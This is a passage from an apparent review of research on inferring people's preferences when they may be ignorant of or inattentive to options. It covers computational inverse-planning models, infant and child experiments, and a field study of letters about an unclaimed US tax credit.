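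In the model, an agent is ignorant of the nearer shop if it believes there is less than a 15% chance that the shop is open. Neither the model nor the named categories covered an agent who had eaten at the shop last week and knew it was open, but didn't think of it today.

### Walkers who miss the notches

Rane and colleagues include construals in the observer's model. Their walkers move through grids containing blocks of three by three squares, a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some blocks have notches in a lighter blue. Ho, Cohen and Griffiths used mazes with similar notches to study missed shortcuts, but here the participants judge someone else's path.

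The model infers the reward R together with T̃, the rules of movement that the walker plans with:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Here ζ is the path, and P(ζ | R, T̃) is the product of the softmax probabilities of the walker's moves. A reward-only model replaces T̃ with the true rules, T.

Each walker crosses three grids. The hard case is a walker who prefers the pink goal but treats the notches as solid. In one grid, she goes to the pink goal because she can reach it without using a notch. In the other two, blocks surround the pink goal, so she settles for the yellow one. She therefore visits yellow twice and pink once, even though she prefers pink.

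A simplified calculation shows why the single pink visit can outweigh the two yellow ones. It ignores the shape of her route and assumes that a walker who thinks both goals are within reach picks the one she prefers 95% of the time.

| The walker | Probability of pink once, then yellow twice |
|---|---|
| Treats notches as solid, prefers pink | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Treats notches as solid, prefers yellow | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |
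| Uses notches, prefers pink | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Uses notches, prefers yellow | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |

If all four kinds of walker are equally likely beforehand, a joint observer puts the probability that she prefers pink at 91%. A reward-only observer, which considers only the last two rows, puts it at 5%. In Rane and colleagues' simulation, the joint model likewise correctly inferred a preference for pink, while the reward-only model assigned a high probability to a preference for yellow. When the walker did use the notches, the two models performed about equally well.

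The joint observer's answer depends on how common she thinks it is to overlook notches. If she starts out thinking that only one walker in ten overlooks them, the same path makes her 68% sure that the walker prefers pink. If she starts out thinking that one in a hundred does, she gives that preference a 21% chance and reaches the same conclusion as the reward-only model.

### How large the error can be

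Rane and colleagues also give a theoretical limit on the cost of ignoring construals. It compares two learners who watch the same agent and then act in the real task. One assumes that the agent planned with the true rules, and the other estimates the agent's construal. The difference in the total reward they collect satisfies:

difference ≤ D × γ × R_max ÷ (1 − γ)²

R_max is the size of the largest reward and γ is the discount rate. D measures the mismatch between the agent's construal and reality. It is calculated by summing, for each move, the differences between the probabilities that T and T̃ give to each place the move might lead, and taking the largest sum.

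The limit is informative when the mistake is small. Suppose γ is 0.9, the largest reward is 1, and the agent thinks that a step always works when it fails 1% of the time. Then D is 0.02, and the learners' totals can differ by at most 1.8. Without the formula, we would know only that they differ by at most 20, since any learner's total must lie between −10 and 10.

The formula gives no useful limit when the agent overlooks a notch. She is sure that she can't move into the square when in fact she can, so D is 2, its highest possible value. The limit is then 180, nine times the largest difference that could occur. Even a single overlooked notch produces this limit, because D depends only on the worst mismatch. Rane and colleagues take the formula as a warning that the error can grow quickly with the mismatch, but in the notched grids, the evidence that ignoring construals causes serious errors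 comes from the simulation.

### What people made of the same walkers

Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people, who watched a replay of each walker crossing the three grids. Participants answered two true-or-false questions, one on whether the walker realised she could go through notches and the other on whether she preferred the pink goal to the yellow one.

| The walker | Participants who inferred the right preference |
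|---|---|
| Uses notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Uses notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Treats notches as solid, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Treats notches as solid, prefers pink | 70% |

The clearest evidence that people reason about construals comes from the last two rows. Both walkers treated the notches as solid and went to yellow more often than pink, so a reward-only observer would infer that both preferred yellow. But 70% of participants said that the pink-lover preferred pink, and only 2% said that the yellow-lover did.

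We can't tell from the 70% how many people worked out the answer. If everyone who failed to work it out went by the number of visits, 70% succeeded. If they guessed instead, half of them would have been right by luck, and the true figure would be 40%. Either way, many people got the hard case wrong, even though the grid was simple and had only one kind of detail to overlook.

The researchers also report that people's average preference judgments correlated at 0.97 with the joint model and at 0.76 with the reward-only model. Each correlation was calculated from only four points, one for each kind of walker, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

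Rane and colleagues told participants that notches can be hard to see, that people might not be paying attention to them, and that each walker always picks her preferred goal if she thinks she can reach it. Participants therefore knew which mistake to look for and could rule out random choices. In the simplified calculation, an observer who thinks that such mistakes are rare gets the hard case wrong, so people without these hints might have done much worse. The experiment shows that people can use construals to infer preferences, but they may think of construals less readily than the results suggest.

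The question about whether the walker "realized" she could go through notches also covers several possibilities. The right answer is "false" if she never learned that notches are open, if she knew the rule but mistook the notch for part of the block, or if she saw the notch but didn't think of using it.

The experiment also did not test whether people recognise indifference. Every walker preferred one goal, and participants had no way to say that a walker liked both equally.

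### What an agent will pay to find out

An observer can learn more from watching whether an agent tries to get information. In *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)*, Aboody and Jara-Ettinger (2020) showed 40 adults an explorer who could collect a map before searching an island for treasure. Participants judged how much the explorer already knew about the treasure's location and how much information she thought the map contained.

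People often confirm what they already know when it is easy to do so, and an explorer who lacks knowledge may skip the map because it is too far away. Whether the explorer collects the map therefore doesn't prove what they knew. Aboody and Jara-Ettinger's model assumes that the explorer weighs the expected information against the effort of getting it. Its predictions correlated with participants' judgments at 0.86.

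Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the treasure could be in any of four places and each wrong dig wastes three hours. An explorer with no idea where to look expects to waste 4.5 hours, so a reliable map is worth a walk of up to 4.5 hours. An explorer who has narrowed it down to two places expects to waste only 1.5 hours. If the map is two hours away and she skips it, she probably knows something already or doubts that the map is any good. If it is five hours away, neither explorer would fetch it, so an observer can't tell what she knows from the fact that she skipped it.

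The same reasoning applies to a commuter who could cross the station hall to read a sign about the coffee. If she doesn't, even when the hall is empty and she has time to spare, she may already know what the sign says, not care, or not have noticed it. An observer who expects people to weigh up every source of information will overlook the last explanation, and so might credit her with knowledge she doesn't have.

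### Pauses, gaze and emotion

A pause can show that someone is considering an option. In the coffee example, one missed coffee lowered the observer's estimate that the commuter would like the free coffee from 50% to 31%. If she also stops briefly in front of the stand before walking on, and commuters do this 40% of the time when they are considering the coffee and 5% of the time otherwise, the estimate falls to about 10%. The pause makes it 84% likely that she considered the coffee, and someone who considers it and still walks past is probably indifferent.

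A pause can also be a sign of distraction. In *No signatures of first-person biases in Theory of Mind judgments about thinking*, Berke, Sterling and colleagues asked 300 people about Alex, a character who solves sliding-block puzzles mentally. Participants saw a puzzle, waited between 12.5 and 52.5 seconds for Alex's solution, and then estimated how much of that pause Alex had spent daydreaming.

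The right answer depends on how hard the puzzle is. A long pause suggests that Alex was distracted if the puzzle is easy, but working steadily if it is hard. If the puzzle is close to impossible, Alex probably knew the solution already. The researchers' model estimates how much thinking a puzzle needs, converts this into time, and treats daydreaming as a possible explanation for any extra delay.

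Observers may judge difficulty by trying the task themselves, and all but six participants said they had tried to solve the puzzles. This could have led slow solvers to excuse Alex's long pauses and fast solvers to attribute them to daydreaming. Berke and colleagues found no sign of this bias, with a correlation of 0.02 between participants' own solving times and their judgments. The confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.16, so a small bias is still possible.

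It is less clear whether people can correct for what they themselves have noticed. An observer who spotted the free coffee at once may find it hard to believe that the commuter missed it. The puzzle study didn't test this, because it compared speed of thinking rather than what people noticed. Daydreaming is a lapse in attention to the whole task, so an observer could judge that the commuter was attentive enough to catch her train without knowing whether the coffee stand was in her plan.

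Gaze seems to offer more precise evidence, because it points to a particular object. Adults take account of what another person can see, but they sometimes overestimate how much she learns from a glimpse, and sometimes forget that she can't see something they can. If the commuter looked straight at a legible sign, her gaze is good evidence against ignorance, but weaker evidence that she used what she saw in her planning. In the maze study by da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, participants kept their eyes on the centre of the screen, yet their awareness of obstacles to either side varied with the plan they were making.

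An agent's emotions become useful evidence when she finds out what she has missed. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) showed participants how agents reacted to an outcome, and varied whether the agents had wanted, expected and caused it. Throughout, participants could tell what the agents wanted.

For the commuter, such a reaction could provide evidence that her morning routine doesn't. If a colleague hands her a free cup and she is delighted, she probably wasn't walking past the stand out of indifference. Surprise would suggest that she hadn't expected free coffee, but it may not separate ignorance from inattention, because people can also be surprised by something they had forgotten. Asking "Since when is it free?" would plausibly point to ignorance and slapping her forehead to inattention, though these are guesses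 that go beyond what Wu and colleagues varied.

### When observers leave beliefs out

Most of these experiments asked participants directly about the agent's knowledge or thoughts. Outside the laboratory nobody asks, and people may not consider the question. In the preprint *Belief Neglect*, Nasvytis, Gershman and Cushman found that participants ignored what other agents believed when they could predict the agents' behaviour without it. Participants seemed to do this by default, and took beliefs into account only after training on a task that required it.

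Nasvytis and colleagues see this as a sensible way to save effort, since working out what someone believes is hard and often doesn't change the prediction. But a shortcut that works for predicting behaviour can fail for inferring values. After a month of kiosk visits, an observer can predict that the commuter will go to the kiosk tomorrow, whether she is ignorant, inattentive or indifferent. The observer doesn't need to consider her beliefs until someone asks whether she would like the free coffee. An observer who then relies on what she usually buys will give the reward-only answer.

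Routine behaviour is also difficult to interpret. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) question the standard account that people understand each other by assuming everyone plans efficiently, given what they know. A commuter who walks to the kiosk out of habit may not be comparing coffees. An observer who treats each visit as a new decision will count twenty visits as twenty pieces of evidence about her taste, when they may all reflect one decision she made last year.

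In discussing their results, Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility that people expect others to act rationally even in situations where they don't. A model that assumes rational agents could then describe observers well but not the people they are observing. If so, a close match between the model's inferences and the participants' is no reason to trust either set of inferences about a commuter whose attention has lapsed.

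People may also infer much more about an agent's beliefs than they say. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025), participants watched an agent collect keys from closed boxes on its way to a goal, then ranked statements about what the agent believed was in the boxes. The study tested whether people favour statements that are accurate, statements that are informative, or statements about a belief that helped cause the agent's actions. The last of these, causal relevance, explained the rankings best.

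In experiments that ask participants to explain behaviour in their own words, a participant may think that an agent disliked a shop and also didn't know it was open, but mention only the reason that seems to have made the difference. An answer that leaves out ignorance therefore doesn't show that the participant ruled it out.

### Not noticing and not knowing

People have the concepts to distinguish inattention from ignorance. "It slipped her mind" means something different from "nobody told her", and the difference affects both blame and inferences about values. Király and Elekes (2021), in *Attention in naïve psychology*, propose that people also have an informal theory of how attention works. On this view, observers expect an agent's current goal to shape which parts of her surroundings she represents for as long as she has that goal.

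An observer with such a theory would expect a commuter hurrying for a train to overlook the coffee stand. If she had half an hour to wait and still ignored it, the observer would take that as a sign of indifference. Király and Elekes present this theory as fitting existing evidence and don't report an experiment testing it.

The experiments with food trucks, doughnut shops and notches don't test it either. The food-truck study rules out inattention by design, the doughnut study codes missing knowledge as a belief, and the notch study has a single question covering both ignorance and inattention. The puzzle study includes a question about attention, but Alex has all the information from the start, so ignorance isn't a possible answer.

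A direct test could keep the behaviour the same and change one fact about the agent's past. Every participant would read that the commuter walked past the free coffee. Half would learn that she had never heard of it, and half that she had read the leaflet on Monday but didn't think of it on Thursday. Participants would then say how likely she was to enjoy the coffee, and whether a friend should tell her about it or just remind her.

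The question about the friend would show whether people distinguish the two explanations at all, and the question about enjoyment would show whether they think people's attention depends on what they value. Participants who think people tend to remember things they would like should give a lower answer about enjoyment for the commuter who forgot the coffee than for the one who never heard of it. Those who think lapses come mostly from habit or haste should give nearly the same answer for both.

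The story would have to mention how busy the commuter was on Thursday. Otherwise some participants would imagine her running for a train and others would imagine her wandering around the station, and their different answers would be weak evidence of how they understand attention.

### Language models as observers

Researchers could give the same stories to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. Its right answers would be harder to interpret than people's, because "never heard of it" and "slipped her mind" are common phrases, and a model could connect the first with telling and the second with reminding without tracking what the commuter knew. A stronger test would describe only events, such as a leaflet on Monday, a phone call on Thursday and a stand around the corner. The model would then have to infer whether she had the information and whether it was likely to be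 in her plan.

The language model would also need to answer the questions about knowledge and preference consistently. If it answers that the commuter had probably never heard of the coffee, it shouldn't also treat her walking past as strong evidence that she dislikes it. Asking each question separately wouldn't reveal this mistake, because each answer might look reasonable by itself.

In another approach, the language model only translates a description of a situation into a formal model of the environment and the agent, and a separate program runs inverse planning on that model. In one game, a player wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and a key opens only doors of a different colour from its own. The language model writes this unusual rule in a formal planning language. The inverse planning program can then calculate probabilities for the player's goal, beliefs, costs and rewards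 together.

This division of labour keeps the answers about knowledge and preference consistent, since both come from one calculation, but the translation can still introduce mistakes. For example, a player might walk past a key she needs. If players in the written model notice everything they can see, the program may infer that she wants a different gem or has misunderstood the rule about colours. It can't infer that she overlooked the key unless the language model has allowed for players who plan with only part of what they can see.

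In the robot studies by Merker, Walker and Bobu, the language model estimates what a typical person would care about, without using the teacher's behaviour. That estimate is least reliable for a teacher with unusual tastes, and the robot would have to look for evidence of those tastes in her demonstrations.

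## Experiments on infants and children as observers

Infants can't rate explanations or say what an agent knew, so psychologists measure how long infants look at events. The results suggest that by their first birthday, babies take some account of what an agent can see. Children seem to take several more years to understand that someone can fail to notice something in plain view.

### Reaching for one of two toys

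Many of these studies adapt a procedure by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, which *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes. Infants of six or nine months watch a hand reach repeatedly for one of two objects until they start to lose interest. The experimenter then swaps the objects' positions, and the hand reaches either to the new place for the same object or to the old place for the other one. Infants look longer when the hand reaches for the other object, even though they have already seen that movement many times. This suggests that they were tracking the object and not just the movement.

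The usual interpretation is that infants who think an agent prefers object A are surprised when the agent takes object B. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review the evidence and discuss a principle of rationality with two parts, efficiency and consistency. Infants who follow it expect agents to take reasonably direct routes to their goals and to stick to their preferences. Inverse planning models make similar assumptions.

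Infants who seem to infer an agent's preference from her reach may only be associating her hand with the object. *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* describes a way to test this. Seven-month-olds watched an agent choose a toy egg over a toy tree, and later looked longer when she took the tree. In a control condition, the tree was absent at first. The agent still reached for the egg, so any association should have been just as strong, but she may have taken it only because there was nothing else. Infants in this one-object procedure tend to look equally long whichever toy she takes later.

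Infants can look longer at an event for reasons other than surprise. In a control experiment in *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, infants first saw a hand take a lone object, which gave them no evidence of a preference. They later looked for 15.4 seconds on average when the hand reached for a concealed object, and for about 7 seconds when it reached for a visible one, so something else about the events must have held their attention. Researchers can therefore infer little from one long look about what an infant expected, and have to compare conditions.

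### An object the agent cannot see

In the control with the egg, no one could see a second toy. Luo and Baillargeon (2007), in *Do 12.5-month-old infants consider what objects others can see*, kept a second toy visible to the infants and varied what the agent knew. A woman repeatedly reached for object A. In one condition, she could see object B through a transparent screen. In the other two, an opaque screen hid B from her, but in one of these she had put B there herself.

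The infants treated the agent's reaches as a sign that she preferred A when she could see B or had put it behind the screen, but not when she had no way of knowing about B. The infants could see B throughout, so if they had relied on their own view of the scene, they would have inferred the same preference every time.

Luo and Johnson (2009), in *Recognizing the role of perception in action at 6 months*, report the same pattern in much younger infants. To block the agent's view of the second object, one experiment used a large screen and the other seated her with her back to it. Infants inferred a preference only when she could detect both objects.

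Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, propose that infants begin by relating actions to a goal and to the real situation, such as any obstacles, without attributing beliefs or desires to the agent. On this view, an infant might think that the opaque screen put B out of reach. But a transparent screen blocks reaching just as much, and infants did infer a preference when the woman could see through it. B was also within reach of the agent who had her back to it, since she could have turned round and taken it.

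*Toward a Mentalistic Account of Early Psychological Reasoning* draws the stronger conclusion that infants take account of the agent's representation of the scene, even when it is less complete than their own. A joint model makes the same inference about ignorance.

### A goal without a preference

*Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* (Hernik and Southgate, 2012) offers another possible reason why infants form no expectation after watching an agent with only one option. Luo and Baillargeon assumed that infants think the agent is after object A but can't predict what it will do once B is available. Hernik and Southgate find this implausible, because an observer who sees someone chase a friend into a crowd will expect the chase to continue without knowing how the chaser feels about everyone in the crowd. They suggest that infants who see an agent repeatedly approach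 a lone object don't attribute a goal to the agent at all, because it hasn't selected one thing over another.

To test this, Hernik and Southgate gave nine-month-olds a different clue to the agent's goal. The infants watched an animated red block approach a lone object four times. For one group, a wall stood in the way and the block went around it. A control group saw the same curved path without a wall. A second object then appeared, and the block approached either the new object or the old one in its new place. In a follow-up, they showed a third group a wall too short to justify the detour. Each group had 16 infants.

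| What the block did at first | Looking time when it approached the new object | Looking time when it approached the old object | Infants who looked longer at the new choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went around a wall in its way | 10.8 s | 7.4 s | 12 of 16 |
| Took the same path with no wall | 5.1 s | 6.0 s | 7 of 16 |
| Made a needlessly wide detour around a short wall | 7.6 s | 9.7 s | 8 of 16 |

Only the infants who had seen an efficient detour looked significantly longer when the block approached the new object. They seem to have expected the block to continue towards the old one, although it had never had a chance to choose between the two. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded 19 other infants from the first experiment, mostly for reasons such as fussiness or not finishing.

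If the result holds, longer looking at a new choice doesn't prove that an infant inferred a preference, because the infant may only have worked out what the agent was trying to reach. The difference matters for inferring an agent's values. A commuter who walks around building works every morning to get to a kiosk is clearly heading for it, but that doesn't show that she would choose it over a free coffee stand she has never heard of.

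Hernik and Southgate's explanation still requires infants to consider what the agent can see. When a screen hides B from the agent, the infant still sees both objects and sees the agent always go to A. To treat the agent as not selecting between objects, the infant has to disregard B because the agent can't see it. The two accounts disagree about whether infants then attribute a goal to the agent, but they agree that infants don't infer that she prefers A to B.

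Infants might also leave B out without thinking about the agent's knowledge. According to *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory*, eight-month-olds' memory of an object is biased towards what another agent saw when that conflicts with what the infants saw themselves. Perhaps the six-month-olds in Luo and Johnson's study remembered the scene roughly as the agent saw it, with B missing or indistinct, and so responded as if there had been only one object. This is speculative, and it explains the 12.5-month-olds' responses less well if the bias fades with age, as the memory study's title suggests.

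### How early, and by what means

Other methods give less consistent results. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* describes work by Sodian and colleagues in which 14-month-olds considered whether an agent's line of sight was blocked. Luo and Johnson had reported that even six-month-olds take into account what others see, but much later Ikeda, Kanakogi and Hirai (2022), in *Visual perspective-taking ability in 7- and 12-month-old infants*, still called it unknown whether infants under 12 months can work this out.

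Tracking a false belief is harder than recognising ignorance, because the observer must represent something that isn't true rather than only leave something out of the agent's view of the world. In *Longer looking to agent with false belief*, Hirshkowitz and Rutherford (2021) found looking patterns consistent with false-belief tracking in infants at seven months but not at six.

Moll, Carpenter and Tomasello (2007) doubt that one-year-olds learn what people know just by watching them look at things. They argue that infants understand handling an object several months before they understand looking at it, and that nobody had shown that children under two can work out what another person can and can't see at a given moment.

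Some evidence comes from infants' choices rather than their looking. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* describes a study in which an adult excitedly asked for one of three toys. The infant knew all three, but the adult had missed one earlier. Twelve-month-olds tended to choose the toy the adult had missed. In another study, one toy was new to the adult and a different toy was new to the infant. Thirteen-month-olds chose the toy new to themselves, while 19-month-olds chose the one new to the adult. Younger infants may therefore keep track of what an adult has missed, but fail to use this when something new catches their own interest.

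The same review says that joint attention, in which infant and adult attend to an object together, plays an important role in what infants think the adult has experienced. This could affect how they interpret inattention. If an infant credits an adult with knowing about a toy only after they have played with it together, she may assume the adult doesn't know about a toy that was merely in view. If the adult then overlooked that toy through inattention, the infant would not infer a lack of interest, but only because she wrongly believed the adult didn't know about it.

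An observer also has to track each agent's preferences and knowledge separately. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* describes an experiment in which 13-month-olds watched one person repeatedly choose a toy but formed no expectation about which toy a second person would choose. But *Vicarious representation* discusses an experiment in which ten-month-olds watched one agent choose a yellow cube over a green pyramid and expected another agent to do the same. The proposed explanation is that infants represent the cube as something for another agent to act on, and apply that representation to the next agent.

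Infants may also assume that knowledge is shared between people, as the title *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* suggests. An infant who assumes that one person knows whatever another knows would make a reward-only mistake when she sees someone pass up a hidden toy, concluding that the person didn't want it.

### Turning the infant design into a model

*Modeling Surprise in a Physically Grounded Joint Inference of Preference* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2024) presents POPKI, an inverse planning model for scenes like Luo and Baillargeon's. The model infers what an agent prefers, can see and knows. Each trial starts with a video of an agent going to one of two objects. In a second video, the agent can see both objects and either makes the same choice or switches.

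The first video has three versions. In one, the agent sees both objects. In another, it sees only the object it goes to. In the third, it looks at both objects, and then barriers come down and hide one of them before the agent moves.

POPKI calculates the probability of each combination of preferences, costs and physical properties as follows:

P(Φ, R, C | s) ∝ the sum over all k and o of P(s | k, R, C, Φ) × P(k | o, k₀) × P(o | s) × P(k₀) × P(R) × P(C)

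Here s is the agent's path, R is the reward it gets from each object, C is the cost of moving, and Φ covers the physics of the scene. The model separately tracks what the agent sees at each moment, o, and which objects the agent knows exist, k, starting from its initial knowledge, k₀. What the agent sees updates what it knows, and it still knows about an object after a barrier hides it.

For each hypothesis, POPKI builds an imagined scene from what the agent is assumed to know, plans a path through it, and compares that path with the agent's actual path. An agent that doesn't know about the second object therefore plans as if it weren't there.

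The model starts with a 50% chance that the agent already knows about an object it hasn't seen. To illustrate the effect of this assumption with a simplified example, suppose an agent takes object A three times, chooses its preferred object 90% of the time when it knows about both, and is equally likely beforehand to prefer either. Surprise is −log₂ of an event's probability, so an event with a probability of one half has 1 bit of surprise. The last column shows how much more surprising it would be for the agent to take B next time than A.

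| What the agent knew when it took A | Chance that it prefers A | Chance that it takes B next | Extra surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| It saw both objects | 99.9% | 10% | 3.2 bits |
| It saw both, then a barrier hid B | 99.9% | 10% | 3.2 bits |
| It saw only A, with a 50% chance that it knew about B | 63% | 39% | 0.6 bits |
| It certainly didn't know about B | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

If the observer isn't sure that the agent was ignorant, the agent's choice of A is still weak evidence of a preference, so a switch to B is mildly surprising. An observer who was certain of the agent's ignorance would find both choices equally surprising.

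The researchers asked 84 adults to rate how surprising the agent's behaviour was, from 0 to 100. The videos came in 24 pairs, each with one expected and one surprising choice. The difference in surprise within a pair was significantly smaller when the agent had seen only one object than in the other two versions. POPKI's surprise differences followed a similar pattern and correlated with people's at 0.85.

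A neural network trained on 360 such trials reached only 0.38. Its surprise score was no lower when the agent had seen only one object, and in 10 of the 24 pairs the score was higher for the expected choice than for the unexpected one.

Much of the 0.85 correlation probably comes from the contrast between the version in which the agent saw only one object and the two in which it had seen both. POPKI's surprise difference was about 2.0 throughout those two versions because of how the researchers standardised its scores. The correlation therefore doesn't show that POPKI predicts people's reactions to individual scenes equally well. The raters were adults, so the study tests a model of adult judgments in scenes adapted from infant research.

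The version with the falling barriers separates what the agent can see from what it knows. An observer who considered only what the agent could see when it moved would treat the hidden object as unknown to the agent, and would be less surprised by a later switch. People were about as surprised as if the agent had seen both objects throughout, so they seem to have assumed that it remembered the hidden one.

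This version also comes closest to testing inattention. An agent that saw B a moment ago may not be thinking of B when it sets off. POPKI can't represent this, because it includes every object the agent knows about in the imagined scene where the agent plans. It would infer a preference for A from a lapse of memory. The infants in Luo and Baillargeon's study appear to have made the same assumption about the woman who put B behind the screen. The assumption was reasonable in her case, but it would mislead an observer about a commuter who read a leaflet on Monday and didn't think of it on Thursday.

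### Children's understanding of uninformed choices and attention

Toddlers may also consider what a person knows when predicting how that person will share rewards. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* describes a study by Sloane and colleagues in which toddlers generally expected rewards to match effort, but not when the person handing out the rewards "ignored relevant information". Rewarding everyone equally may show indifference to effort, but only if the person knew who did the work. "Ignored" could mean that the person never had the information or that she had it and didn't use it.

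Older children can answer questions directly. Jara-Ettinger, Floyd, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2017), in *Children understand that agents maximize expected utilities*, ran seven experiments with four- and five-year-olds. They concluded that children expect people to choose based on the costs and rewards those people anticipate, which may differ from the real ones. A child who understands this can give less weight to an uninformed choice as evidence of what someone likes, and can predict that the person may choose differently after learning more.

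Failing to think of an option differs from being mistaken about it. Flavell, Green and Flavell (1995), in *The Development of Children's Knowledge About Attentional Focus*, asked whether children understand that attention is selective. Most six- and eight-year-olds, but few four-year-olds, recognised that someone concentrating on one thing pays little or no attention to other things that are irrelevant to the task.

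Suppose a four-year-old sees the commuter hurry past the free coffee with her eyes on the departure board. If the child thinks that people attend to everything in front of them, the child has no reason to suspect that the commuter failed to notice the coffee, and may well conclude that she doesn't want it. The child would not conclude this if a wall had hidden the stand. This prediction goes beyond the results of Flavell and colleagues, who asked about attention, not preferences.

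The infant studies measured looking, while Flavell and colleagues gave children the harder task of reasoning about what someone else was attending to, so these studies don't establish that children understand ignorance five years before they understand inattention. A fairer comparison would use Luo and Baillargeon's procedure but leave object B in plain view of an agent who is absorbed in something else. If infants inferred that she preferred A, they would be treating whatever is in view as part of her choice. If they didn't, they might understand that she had overlooked B, or they might think that she couldn't see it. The experimenter could distinguish these two explanations by having her handle B at the start, so that she clearly knew about it.

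## Field data on unclaimed benefits, unconsidered products and unclicked results

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew what the agent could see because they had arranged the scene. When someone leaves a tax refund unclaimed, renews an expensive insurance plan or scrolls past a hotel, nobody knows the cause. Researchers can still change one thing, such as a price or the wording of a letter, and check which explanation fits the change in behaviour.

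### Letters about an unclaimed tax credit

The US government pays the earned income tax credit through the tax system to working people on low incomes. About a quarter of those who qualify don't claim it, and a typical non-claimant gives up about $1,100, or 33 days' income. Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, tested possible reasons for not claiming in a field experiment with the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

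They sent letters to 35,050 people in California who had filed a tax return for 2009 and seemed to qualify for a benefit they hadn't claimed. None had responded to a first notice a few months earlier. To claim, they only had to sign a one-page worksheet and return it in a stamped envelope. People who claimed received $511 on average.

Each person got a randomly chosen version of the letter. Of those who got the basic version, with a simple notice and a short worksheet, 23% claimed. The table shows how each change to the letter affected that share.

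| Change to the letter | Effect on the share who claimed |
|---|---|
| Dense, two-sided notice | −6 points |
| Longer worksheet | −4 points |
| Maximum payment in the headline | +8 points |
| Time needed to fill in the worksheet | −1 point |
| Promise of no penalty for honest mistakes | 0 points |
| Flyer explaining the rules and payments | −4 points |
| "Good news" message on the envelope | −1 point |
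| Headline saying that the reader may have earned the refund by working | −1 point |
| Headline saying that four out of five people claim | −4 points |

The effects of the promise, the envelope and the headline about work were too small to distinguish from chance, and the effect of stating the time was borderline.

These results are hard to explain by indifference. Of the people who got the simple notice with the payment in its headline, 31% claimed, compared with 14% of those who got both the dense notice and the longer worksheet. The letters were assigned at random, so both groups should have wanted the money equally. At least 17 in 100 people would therefore claim after the better letter but not after the worse one. An observer who concluded that everyone who ignored the worse letter didn't want the credit would be wrong about at least about a fifth of them.

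People due more money didn't claim more often. Among those with dependents, 15% of people due less than $500 claimed, as did 14% of those due $4,000 or more. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that people considered the credit and decided it wasn't worth the trouble, because larger amounts should then have led more people to claim. However, the amounts weren't randomly assigned, and someone who has already passed up $4,000 twice may have an unusual reason.

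The two headlines at the bottom of the table addressed stigma. Someone may want the money but dislike taking a government benefit, which would give claiming a negative value. Neither headline increased claims, and in an online survey of 2,800 people, fewer than 4% disagreed with the statement that they respect anyone who claims the credit. Stigma therefore seems to be a minor cause here, although the headlines may have failed to reduce it. The promise about penalties also had no effect, but it may have failed to reassure people. Those surveyed put the chance of an audit at 23% on average, when the true rate was about 2%.

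There is better evidence of ignorance. Bhargava and Manoli also surveyed 1,139 clients of tax clinics for people on low incomes, and only 54% had heard of the credit. After reading about it, a third of those who qualified still thought they didn't. The headline with the payment may have helped correct this belief, since people in the online survey who saw a headline offering up to $457 put their chance of qualifying 24 percentage points higher than people who saw the basic notice.

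Larger amounts could be less persuasive. Among people with dependents, a headline advertising up to $3,043 raised claims by 13 points, while headlines advertising more than $5,000 raised them by only about 5. Bhargava and Manoli suggest that some readers thought they would already have heard of such a large payment if they were entitled to it.

The effect of simplification is harder to classify. The simple notice contained less information than the dense one, so extra information can't explain people's response to it. In the online survey, those who read the dense notice were 18 percentage points less likely to answer a question about it correctly, and they reported reading it less carefully. The notice gave them the facts, so by the definitions used here they were inattentive. But a reader who doesn't take in that she qualifies will behave just like someone who never received the letter.

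The flyer shows that people can be given information without becoming better informed, since it lowered both comprehension and the payment people expected in the survey. In the coffee example, the observer became almost certain that the commuter was indifferent when she walked past after learning everything. The observer couldn't be nearly so sure after only handing her a flyer.

### Sending the same information twice

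The letter with the dense notice and the longer worksheet nearly repeated the first notice, yet 14% of its recipients claimed. There was no control group without a letter, but Bhargava and Manoli conclude from the timing of the claims that late replies to the first notice explain almost none of the response.

If the second notice worked only as a reminder, the 14% had been inattentive. But some of them may never have received or opened the first notice, in which case the second one informed them. Others may have taken a second letter from the tax agency as a sign that they really did qualify.

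In the three years before the one in question, 29% of the sample had claimed the credit at least once. Many of these people must have known that it existed, although some may have left it to a tax preparer or thought that they no longer qualified. If ignorance of the credit were the main obstacle, the letters should have had less effect on past claimants than on the others. But 23% of past claimants responded, compared with 22% of the whole sample.

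The effect of a reminder should fade sooner than the effect of learning something new, so people's behavior a year later is also informative. For 2010, 24.5% of the sample claimed the credit on their tax returns, compared with 15.8% for 2008. This suggests that the letters taught people something, or that claiming became a habit. The comparison assumes that without the letters, people would have claimed about as often after 2009 as before.

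A comparison between the letters points the other way. When a more effective letter led someone to claim for 2009, it raised her chance of claiming for 2010 by only about 9 percentage points. So for most people who needed a good letter to claim, the letter didn't lead to a second claim. They may have forgotten about the credit or no longer qualified because their income had changed.

Bhargava and Manoli also describe a vaccination trial by Milkman and colleagues, in which everyone received a letter about flu shots. Some of the letters also asked readers to write down the date they planned to go, and significantly more of those readers got vaccinated. The prompt contained no new facts about the vaccine, and it wouldn't have helped people who didn't want the vaccine. It probably worked by getting people to plan the visit for a particular day, although writing down a date may also make people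 reluctant to put it off.

### Which price moved

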